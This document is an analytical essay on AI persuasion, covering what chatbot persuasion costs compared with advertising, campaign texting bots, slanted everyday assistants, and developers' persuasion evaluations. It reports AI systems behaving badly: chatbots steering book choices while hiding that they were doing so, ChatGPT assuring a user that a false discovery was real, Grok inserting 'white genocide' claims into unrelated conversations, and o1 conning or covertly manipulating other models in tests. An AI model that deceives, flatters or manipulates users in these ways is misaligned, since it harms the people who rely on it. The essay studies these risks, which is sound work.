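Campaign professionals told Chen and colleagues that YouTube advertisements cost about $50 per 1,000 views during the 2024 election, or 5 cents per view. If every view had the full 5-point effect found in the experiment, persuading one voter would cost $1. That figure is far too low, because participants had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention.

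Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of the effect would remain one day after someone saw the video as an unskippable advertisement in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. With that reduction, they estimated a cost of $100 per persuaded voter. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect in the same way.

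| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Cost per voter, advertisement | Cost per voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement's cost from the bottom row and the chatbot's from the top. Chen and colleagues were open about choosing the assumptions most favourable to the chatbot, which makes sense for setting an upper limit on its advantage. Even then, the chatbot cost about half as much at best. The comparison is therefore good evidence that chatbots were not a dramatically cheaper way to win support in early 2025, but poor evidence that they were cheaper at all.

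Using the same discount for both probably underestimates the chatbot, because someone who types replies must be paying some attention, while a person waiting for a YouTube video may look away. But to be cheaper, the chatbot would have to keep a share of its effect at least 48 times as large as the share the advertisement keeps. If advertisements keep more than about 2%, that is impossible unless the chatbot persuades people better in real life than in an experiment. If advertisements keep 14% and chatbots 60%, a persuaded voter costs $7 by advertisement and $80 to $123 by chatbot.

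There are also reasons to expect chatbots to have considerably less effect outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta. Of those who took the survey for $1, 59% said nothing to the chatbot.

Better models narrow the cost gap between chatbots and advertisements but don't close it. In the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as a campaign advertisement on immigration and 2.3 times as persuasive on the minimum wage. With equal discounts applied to both, advertisements would still be 20 to 50 times cheaper. They would be even cheaper at the prices in Google's data, $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views.

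The experts were estimating how much of the immediate effect would remain after a day, so their 14% already allows for some fading. Applying it to an effect measured five weeks later counts part of the fading twice, which makes advertisements look more expensive than the experts' answers imply.

### What field experiments on campaigns have found

The price of $7 per voter is nevertheless too low for a major election. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements in the 2024 American presidential race, according to figures that Simon and Altay (2025) cite in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. At $7 each, that would have won over about 190 million people, more than the number who voted. The two sides' spending partly cancelled out, and later advertisements surely achieve less than early ones. But the main reason is probably that opinions about presidential candidates are much harder to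 change than opinions about college tuition.

Coppock and colleagues showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to 34,000 people in survey experiments. An advertisement changed how favourably people saw a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Participants had to watch the advertisements. If 14% of the 0.7-point effect remained outside the experiment, a campaign paying 5 cents per view would spend about $50 per vote, before any of the effect faded. If only 1% remained, it would spend about $700.

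Field experiments don't require guessing how much to discount laboratory results, because researchers randomly choose which voters a real campaign contacts. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 such experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Their nine new experiments, valuable mostly because there had been little evidence on personal contact, also averaged zero. These averages can't exclude an effect of a tenth of a percentage point, which would take an enormous experiment to detect.

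Two larger experiments that Simon and Altay describe come closer to detecting effects of that size. In one, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months. The resulting differences in turnout were small, and detectable only because the experiment was so large. In the other, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or political knowledge. The second experiment is a weaker test of one-sided persuasion, because removing both parties' advertisements would change little if they had been cancelling each other out.

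The first is evidence against the idea that repetition can make up for weak messages, but it doesn't settle what repeated conversations with a chatbot would do.

How much of their persuasive effect chatbots lose outside the laboratory is still largely a guess. The nearest measurement is an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which hidden arguments from an everyday assistant had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. A campaign chatbot that openly discusses its subject should lose less of its effect than that, if people agree to talk to it.

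Chatbots may be better value when a campaign wants people to act immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 to 19.7 percentage points. If campaigns could get the same result at Chen and colleagues' recruitment prices, each extra signature would cost $12 to $29. If the effect is discounted to 14% of its measured size, each would cost about $90 to $205. A signature also still counts if the signer later changes their mind. In Hackenburg and colleagues' review of earlier petition experiments, the chatbots' effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. The eight chatbot strategies they tested had similar effects, so they suggest that the main obstacle is getting people to engage at all.

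### Cheap content and scarce attention

Simon and Altay, who argue against alarm about AI and elections, say that AI-made falsehoods can change an election only if AI helps liars more than it helps honest sources, people see the falsehoods, and the falsehoods persuade them. They consider getting people to see the falsehoods the main bottleneck. The internet already holds vast amounts of misleading material that hardly anyone reads, and a person can make more without AI by taking a photograph out of context or lying. Adding more changes little unless people were looking for such material and could not find it.

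Simon and Altay had made a similar argument with Hugo Mercier in *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023). Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and see very little misinformation. The three reasoned that AI would therefore have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for its net effect to favor misinformation. They noted that their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with competitive media.

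In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan, Alexandra Siegel and Yamil Velez reach a similar conclusion about politics in general. They expect AI to reinforce people's existing habits more than change them, and they think durably changing public opinion on a large scale will remain difficult. They make two important exceptions. AI removes limits on how much groups with few resources can write and monitor, and governments that control AI development may build their preferred account of events into the technology.

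The scarcity of attention is a strong reason to doubt that more text means more persuasion. Two findings support this argument: the AI accounted for very little of the costs in Chen and colleagues' study, and Tappin found that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness. The argument is weaker for persuasive chatbots that can rely mostly on facts, because much of the evidence concerns misinformation, which people can avoid by sticking to sources they trust. It is also weaker for an assistant that people use every day, because it already has their attention.

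AI may also help its users win attention. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, 2026) notes that opportunities to distribute content have grown along with the ability to make it, and that much AI-made content is designed to attract clicks, rank high in searches or exploit social media algorithms. Total attention is limited, so one side's gain is another's loss, but a campaign only needs to beat its opponent. Simon and Altay themselves accept that AI content could matter more where few other messages circulate, which is more true of many local elections than of a presidential race.

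### Text conversations in the 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns began using chatbots to converse with voters by text message ahead of the 2026 midterms. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate's style, talk with thousands of voters at once and record what each voter wants, which the campaign can then use in later messages. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns were experimenting with the technology to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

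Andrew Missey, co-founder of Convos, one of the vendors, told the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections that its software answers voters' questions about a candidate instead of sending a block of text and a link (*A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*). OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), a version of the NPR report, reports that Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that number.

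Another vendor, Vector Political, told OPB that about 5–10% of people reply to a text, and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, 0.5–2% of everyone contacted would have a long conversation, or 5,000 to 20,000 people per million. The share was similar for Chen and colleagues' advertisement, where 0.9% of viewers wrote at least two messages, though ten texts make a more substantial conversation.

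If each long conversation had the 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, a million texts would win between 250 and 1,000 supporters. At an illustrative 3 cents per text, each supporter would cost $30 to $120, or at least $210 with the 14% discount. Texting would then cost about as much as the other ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot.

These response rates come from a company that sells the service, and they measure engagement rather than persuasion. Someone who texts for an hour may be a loyal supporter, a bored opponent or someone trying to make the bot say something silly. Others in the texting industry told NPR that political texts are a limited and annoying tool, and that AI won't improve them. A campaign could measure the effect of the AI's texts fairly easily by randomly choosing which numbers on its list receive them, then surveying both groups and checking turnout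 records.

AI can answer voters who reply to a campaign's texts. Campaigns could already send millions of texts, but they needed staff or volunteers to answer the replies. Convos' chief executive, Tom Carroll, says its bots answer within 30 seconds in any language. Voters may not give politics any more attention than before, but a campaign can make better use of the attention it gets.

It is too early to judge the 2026 campaign by what is publicly known. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) notes that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data-driven methods while relying heavily on digital advertising and the data firm Cambridge Analytica. The most important uses of AI in the midterms may likewise remain unknown until 2027 or later. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn against treating the absence of an AI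 catastrophe in the 2024 elections as a sign of stability.

### Covert influence operations

Covert influence operations, in which a government or company secretly runs accounts that pose as ordinary people, have more to gain from cheap writing than open campaigns do. They need many different voices, often in a foreign language, and AI can supply these without a large staff of writers. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' expectation that AI will most help groups with few resources.

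The number of accounts or posts is a poor measure of influence. Suppose an operation runs 1,000 accounts that each post 100 times a day. If each post gets two views from real people, the operation's 100,000 daily posts get 200,000 views. A single popular video could easily exceed that. Many of the views may also come from the same few people, or from people who already agree with the message.

AI developers can count the text an influence operation generates with their models, but they usually can't see who reads it, because the readers are on other companies' platforms. A developer's report on an operation it has caught is therefore much better evidence of how much the operation wrote than of how many people it reached. To measure persuasion, researchers would also need to compare readers with similar people who had not seen the posts.

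Low readership is less reassuring if the operation targets a few influential readers. A hundred views are negligible in a national election, but they could matter if they include the staff who brief a minister.

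## Studies of influence in everyday chatbot use

Everyday chatbots can shift opinions even when nobody has told them to persuade, and they can strongly steer choices when people ask for a recommendation. Users start the conversation, so nobody has to pay to reach them. But people rarely talk to chatbots about politics and hardly ever ask them how to vote, which limits how much political influence a slanted assistant can have.

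### What people use chatbots for

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter freesystems, cites surveys finding that about half of American adults use AI chatbots. It analysed data Anthropic released on conversations from April and May 2026. Politics was the main subject of about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, ranking 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

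The share of chatbot conversations that are political depends on how "political" is defined and how close an election is. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations in the last week of September, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in 5.75% of them, and elections or voting in 0.51%. Users asked for a voting recommendation in about one conversation in 10,000. Freesystems found that holding a primary in May raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%.

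A small share of conversations can still involve many people. Someone who has 200 conversations a year, 0.5% of them political, has one political conversation a year on average. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election. In it, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters, said they had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote. Velez and colleagues expect that most people who raise politics with a chatbot follow politics closely, and the views of such people tend to be the hardest to change.

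Emotional support and companionship are also a major use of chatbots, according to Tappin in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*. In an experiment he describes, people felt less lonely after spending 15 minutes talking to the language model GPT-3 or after talking to a stranger online, but not after watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts.

That relief may give people a reason to come back, which makes it more plausible that an AI companion could have as much influence as a charismatic partner, as Barnes worries. But the experiment measured loneliness, not whether the chatbot changed anyone's opinions.

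### Political influence without an instruction to persuade

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Some researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet themselves. Both groups learned about the same amount, and chatbots reduced belief in misinformation as much as searching did.

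Accurate answers can still shift opinions, because the writer chooses which facts to include. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots' summaries of historical events influenced readers' social and political opinions, though nobody had designed the summaries to persuade. Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that the shifts were subtle and occurred even when the chatbot gave accurate information in reply to a neutral question.

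Some of this influence may be harmless or even desirable. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models, then compared the changes in their views with those in deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a cross-section of the public studies balanced material and discusses it in groups. About 44% of the people who talked to a model about the proposals said it had changed their views. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, which suggests that the models' influence was partly like that of good information. But this is an average across many proposals, so it doesn't rule out that the models had a harmful slant on a particular one.

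A deliberately biased model can also change the views of people who don't know it is biased. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Participants who talked to a covertly biased model were more likely to shift toward its position than those who talked to a neutral one. The researchers chose subjects on which few people held firm views, which made persuasion easier.

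This influence is much weaker when users choose the subject, as in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment on universal basic income. The hidden arguments moved about 1% of people to the assistant's side on a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. One open conversation moved 21%. The assistant mentioned the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that comes up easily and added prompts about economics to the home page. Sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

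They also ran a smaller test, closer to asking a slanted assistant a direct question, in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It described social media favourably to some participants and gave others a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of passing remarks about basic income. About 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. A slanted assistant therefore probably has the most influence on subjects that people ask it about, which are mostly not political.

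### Chatbots that steer purchases

Shopping gives a chatbot a better opportunity to influence the user, because the user wants a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading models. Software secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

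| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed first in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Placed first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

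The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Most participants noticed no bias, and only 14.6% reported any when the chatbot hid its intent.

Putting sponsored books first worked about as poorly in a chat as on a search page, so the conversation format made little difference by itself. The large effect came from instructing the models to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly. Warning people and labelling the books barely helped, and the difference between 61.2% and 55.5% could be due to chance.

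The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but people were most likely to choose one when the model added caveats about the other books or described them only briefly. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. Still, a dull description of a rival product is hard to recognise as advertising, and an assistant could describe a political party's policies in the same way.

After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. The share who kept the book was similar in every group, at 30% to 39%. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots really convinced people, since those who had merely given in would have taken the money more often. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Many of them can't have cared much which book they got, which made them easy to influence.

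When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade them. Nearly everyone else stuck with their decision. A real advertiser might persuade more people than this experiment did by promoting only books that suit the reader, but people would probably think harder about a car or a pension than about a book.

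The results show that an assistant can strongly influence millions of small decisions that people are happy to delegate. They are weaker evidence about votes, because so few people ask an assistant to choose a candidate. They also provide little evidence about a leader making a decision with serious consequences, because a leader has far more reason than a book buyer to check the alternatives.

### Why shared slants do not cancel out

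Suppose a million voters each ask a different friend about a referendum. The friends are quite biased, with a typical slant of 5 points on a 100-point scale, but some lean one way and some the other. If their slants are independent, the typical slant of the average answer is

5 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.005 points

If all million voters instead ask one assistant with a slant of 1 point, the average slant is 1 point, 200 times as large. The assistant is less biased than almost every friend, but it has far more influence on the result.

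Friends aren't really independent, because many of them watch the same television channels and read the same newspapers. If s is the typical slant of each source and ρ is the correlation between any two, the typical slant of the average across a very large number of sources is

s × √ρ

With s = 5 and a correlation of 0.04, that is 1 point, the same as the assistant's. So how serious a shared slant is depends on how varied people's sources were before they started asking chatbots. It is more serious in a country with many competing outlets than in one where most people already got their news from the same broadcaster.

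Having several companies' assistants reduces the overall slant only if they lean in different directions. Four equally popular assistants with independent slants of 1 point would have an average slant of about half a point. But in 2024, researchers at Berkeley and Chicago tested 18 language models in a simulated election and found that their responses favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump. This lean was stronger after post-training. The researchers also had 935 registered voters talk to three models, and some of the voters changed their views, though nobody had told the models to persuade them. *DeliberationBench* found no significant overall differences between models in how they influenced people. Switching to another company's assistant may therefore bring less variety than switching newspapers.

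An overall measure of bias can also hide large slants on individual issues. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compared 31 models with legislators, judges and American voters. The models' overall partisan preference seemed small because their extreme views on different subjects offset one another. Some of those slants might cancel out in a general election, where voters weigh many issues, but they wouldn't in a referendum on a single issue.

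*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that small nudges, such as highlighting one perspective over another, can compound into significant influence. Their effects clearly add up across people, but there is weaker evidence that they build up within one person. In the basic income experiment, the third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views shifted no more.

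As a rough calculation, suppose 40 million people vote, 13% of them ask a chatbot about the election, and a slant shared by the chatbots' answers causes 1% of those who ask to switch to the same side. Those 52,000 switches would change the margin by 104,000 votes, enough to overturn a lead of 100,000 but not 200,000. The 1% rate is only an assumption, and the true rate could easily be much lower for a presidential race.

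A shared slant can also appear suddenly. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That attempt was so clumsy that users noticed at once. A subtler slant might last longer, but Velez and colleagues point out that it must still appear in what the chatbot writes. Outsiders can ask the same questions every week and look for changes, which they can't do with private conversations between friends.

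Users may also notice the slant. Participants with the slanted assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as everyone else. A reputation for bias can also weaken a chatbot's influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports on an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had heard that it was politically biased. Unfortunately, this also applies when the chatbot is right and the accusation is false.

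### What people would have read or heard instead

Tappin objects to treating a chatbot's effect as a fixed property of the chatbot. He argues that its effect on society depends on what people would have done otherwise:

effect of using the chatbot = outcome with the chatbot − outcome with whatever it replaced

If an assistant moves someone 2 points toward a party, but the newspaper they used to read would have moved them 3 points the same way, switching to the assistant reduces the influence by a point.

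The evidence on political knowledge fits this argument. Chatbots appear to be better than no information and about as good as searching the internet. Tappin finds mixed results when chatbots are compared with material written by scientific organisations, and chatbots sometimes leave people less accurate. Much of this research used older versions of ChatGPT.

He makes the same point about sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users. A study in *Science* reported that AI models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. But the humans were mostly advice columnists or strangers on Reddit. A worried person would be more likely to ask a friend, who might be just as flattering.

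This is a good reason not to count every change of opinion after a chatbot conversation as damage. But a comparison for the average person can miss the danger of a shared error. If a million people each replace a different unreliable source with the same, usually better assistant, the typical person may become better informed while the country becomes more exposed to any mistake the assistant makes. To measure this added risk, researchers would need to know how varied the old sources were as well as how accurate they were.

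The comparison also changes as more people adopt AI. Tappin notes that the friend you would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot. The choice of comparison matters legally because the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and cause significant harm. As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify which alternative to use.

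### Delusions reinforced by chatbots

The most extreme reports of everyday influence concern people who developed or deepened delusions during long conversations with a chatbot. In August 2025, the New York Times described a Canadian man who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He repeatedly asked whether this was real, and ChatGPT assured him it was. He began to doubt it after asking Google's chatbot, Gemini, for a second opinion.

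In a case like this, the transcript can show that the chatbot encouraged a false belief, but not whether the person would have developed a similar belief without the chatbot, perhaps with the help of an online forum.

Nobody has reliably measured how often chatbots cause delusions. The nearest figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With around 800 million weekly users, that would be roughly 560,000 people. But many people have psychosis or mania for reasons unrelated to AI, and some of them use ChatGPT. To find out how many cases the chatbot caused or worsened, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

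Even a very low rate can produce many cases. If a chatbot reinforces a serious delusion in one user in 100,000, an assistant with 500 million users would do so 5,000 times. Each case might be a dramatic example of influence, but the chance for any particular user would be 0.001%. A persuader who targeted twenty officials without knowing who was vulnerable, and needed to influence just one, would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of succeeding.

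People in these cases also partly select themselves. Those who keep talking for hundreds of hours are likely to be the ones who find the chatbot most convincing, whereas someone trying to persuade a particular minister can't count on the minister to keep talking. A sycophantic chatbot also usually builds on the user's own ideas, so it may strengthen a suspicion the user already has. It is harder to get someone to adopt a belief that the persuader has chosen and that the person has reasons to reject.

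## Developers' tests for dangerous levels of persuasion

AI developers have tried to define how persuasive a model must be before it becomes dangerous. Their tests give a fair idea of whether a model can shift the opinions of paid participants in one sitting, but not of whether it could get a specific person who is wary to act against their own interests. That second ability matters most for the risk of AI persuading key people.

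### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's plan for tracking catastrophic risks, included persuasion as one of four risk categories. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, whereas a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of ability at almost no cost. It therefore defined each risk level for persuasion by comparison with human persuaders.

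| Level | What the model can do | Why it matters, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Match a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Like hiring a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
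| Critical | Get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

Under these rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and had to stop developing one that still scored Critical. The company called its thresholds speculative.

Medium and High mostly describe the mass route. Critical resembles superhuman persuasion in the strong sense, but the key-person route requires less. A model that succeeds 5% of the time is far from persuading "almost anyone", but it would probably win over at least one of twenty officials. A model could therefore endanger governments while remaining well below Critical.

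The High level is difficult to test because people who change a whole country usually have an organisation, an audience and good timing, and an experiment can't give a chatbot any of these. The models that later beat champion debaters clearly exceed the description of Medium, but that doesn't show whether they would count as High.

### How o1 got its Medium rating

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) gave o1 a Medium rating for persuasion, based on four tests. In two of them, people judged which text was more persuasive, and the other two used another AI model as the target.

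The main test used ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI collected posts along with persuasive replies that people had written, and had its models write their own. Human evaluators then graded the replies from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 grades. A reply from o1 had roughly an 80–90% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI would have counted anything above 95% as clearly superhuman.

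In another test, people compared pairs of short political messages and picked the more persuasive one. A version of o1 without safeguards won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. The version with safeguards refused to write the messages, so it had no score. A test of a safeguarded model may measure its refusals more than its ability to persuade, and somebody who removes the safeguards will get that ability.

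### Why seeming persuasive is a poor guide

Evaluators in the ChangeMyView test had to guess how o1's replies would affect the people who had posted the opinions, because those people never saw the replies. An evaluator who already agreed with a reply could give it a 5 without changing their mind, and one who disagreed might give it a 4 for being well written.

People's impressions can be useful. In the petition experiments described earlier, participants' reports of how much they had learned were a good guide to which versions of the AI changed opinions most, though not to which got the most signatures. But the participants were describing a conversation they had just had about their own views.

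A ranking also doesn't show how much more persuasive the model is. If human replies on Reddit vary in persuasiveness as much as the campaign advertisements described earlier, and follow a bell curve, a model at the 84th percentile would be only about 1.5 times as persuasive as the average person, and one at the 95th about 1.8 times, even if the evaluators ranked every reply perfectly. A model only slightly more persuasive than the best human would score 100%, the same as a model ten times as persuasive as any human.

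### AI models as targets

For the other two tests, OpenAI had o1 try to manipulate GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, o1 played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. With its safeguards, o1 got a payment in 27% of 1,000 conversations but took only 4% of the available money, so the average payment was about $15. The version without safeguards got paid less often but took slightly more in total.

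In the MakeMeSay test, a model playing the manipulator had to get GPT-4o to say a secret word, such as "crate", without GPT-4o being able to guess the word afterwards. The o1 models won about 20% more often than GPT-4o did as the manipulator. The test is useful because it measures a kind of covert influence without asking the model to do anything harmful, so the model has no reason to refuse.

Testing on simulated targets is cheap and harms nobody, and a developer can repeat a conversation thousands of times. But the language model playing the target may give in to tactics that people would resist, or resist tactics that work on people. Akbulut and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones, probably because the simulated users behaved differently. In the planning game described earlier, OpenAI's o3 could struggle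 to persuade a simulated target and still outperform humans at persuading real people.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion as a tracked category. To qualify for tracking, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

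OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion did not meet.

The decision is understandable for mass persuasion. Shifts in opinion build up gradually and mostly fade, so they are rarely instantaneous and can often be remedied. But if an AI persuaded a leader to start a war, the harm would be severe, immediate and irreversible. This danger most obviously fails the criterion of being measurable, but the difficulty of measuring it isn't evidence that it is small.

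OpenAI also created a list of research categories for dangers that it could not yet measure rigorously, but persuasion is not on it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had considered persuasion one of the best features of the original framework, objected to the omission in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI kept a small part of the old persuasion category by including successful social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) in its research category for models that carry out long plans without human direction.

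### Google DeepMind's tests of opinion and behaviour

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and would likely cause additional harm on a severe scale as a result.

Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described a test with 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot with instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The others read cards that argued for one side. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level or come close to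 the lower threshold that serves as a warning. It did not say how large an effect would have triggered the warning, so outsiders cannot easily check the conclusion.

Measuring people's views before and after they read a text is a clear improvement on asking them which text seems persuasive. Anthropic published an early test of this kind, *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models*, in 2024. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, read a short argument for it by a person or a model, and rated their agreement again. The arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, changed ratings about as much as the human ones did. Chen and colleagues' criticism that researchers skip the reception step also applies to this test. Another limitation is that participants couldn't reply to the argument.

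Akbulut and colleagues extended Google DeepMind's test to nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Besides policy, participants discussed how to invest a hypothetical sum of money or which of two invented dietary supplements to take. The table shows where talking to the AI had a significantly larger effect than reading the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
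|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened the view people already held | Yes | Yes | No |
| Got people to change sides | Yes | Yes | Only when told to use manipulative tactics |
| Got people to sign a petition or ask to see an adviser | Yes | No | No |
| Got people to commit bonus money | No | Yes | No |

The last row comes closest to measuring costly action. The AI didn't significantly increase donations to a political cause or spending on a supplement trial. It did get more people to stake a small bonus on the investment strategy they had just chosen, but they hoped to profit, and it is easier to persuade someone that a bet is good than to persuade them to make a sacrifice.

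The studies also show why developers can't measure persuasion just by counting manipulative tactics in transcripts. Akbulut and colleagues' model used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies on public policy when told to use them, compared with 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions usually had similar effects on people. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, and attacks on an outside group correlated with more. The tactics may not have caused these differences, since the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

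Results from one group did not generalize well to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Results from volunteers probably generalize even less well to a head of government.

### What developers measure in 2026

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the critical level for harmful manipulation but still calls it exploratory. The April update added lower warning levels for some other dangers, including biological weapons, but not for manipulation. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models that reach the manipulation level, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both reasons apply much better to mass persuasion than to the persuasion of a leader who makes one decision in a crisis.

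OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, again recognises harmful manipulation as a risk. Its description of the risk focuses on influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate the public. OpenAI has set three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, for weapons such as biological ones, and for loss of control over AI, but none for manipulation. It considers its approach to manipulation early-stage and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds.

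Monitoring is useful for measuring persuasion because it covers real users who have real decisions to make and may talk to the same model for months. But it has no control group, so a developer can't tell what those users would have done otherwise. It also works best on campaigns that leave a pattern across many accounts. A single conversation in which a minister receives persuasive bad advice may look like thousands of ordinary ones.

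### The missing test of a guarded person

A direct test of strong-sense persuasion would choose the targets in advance, include people who distrust the persuader, give the AI months to persuade them, and count how many make a serious sacrifice. The existing tests differ on every point. Participants in the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues also could not leave the browser window, because they might have discovered that the charities were fictitious, whereas a leader can ask an intelligence agency to check a claim.

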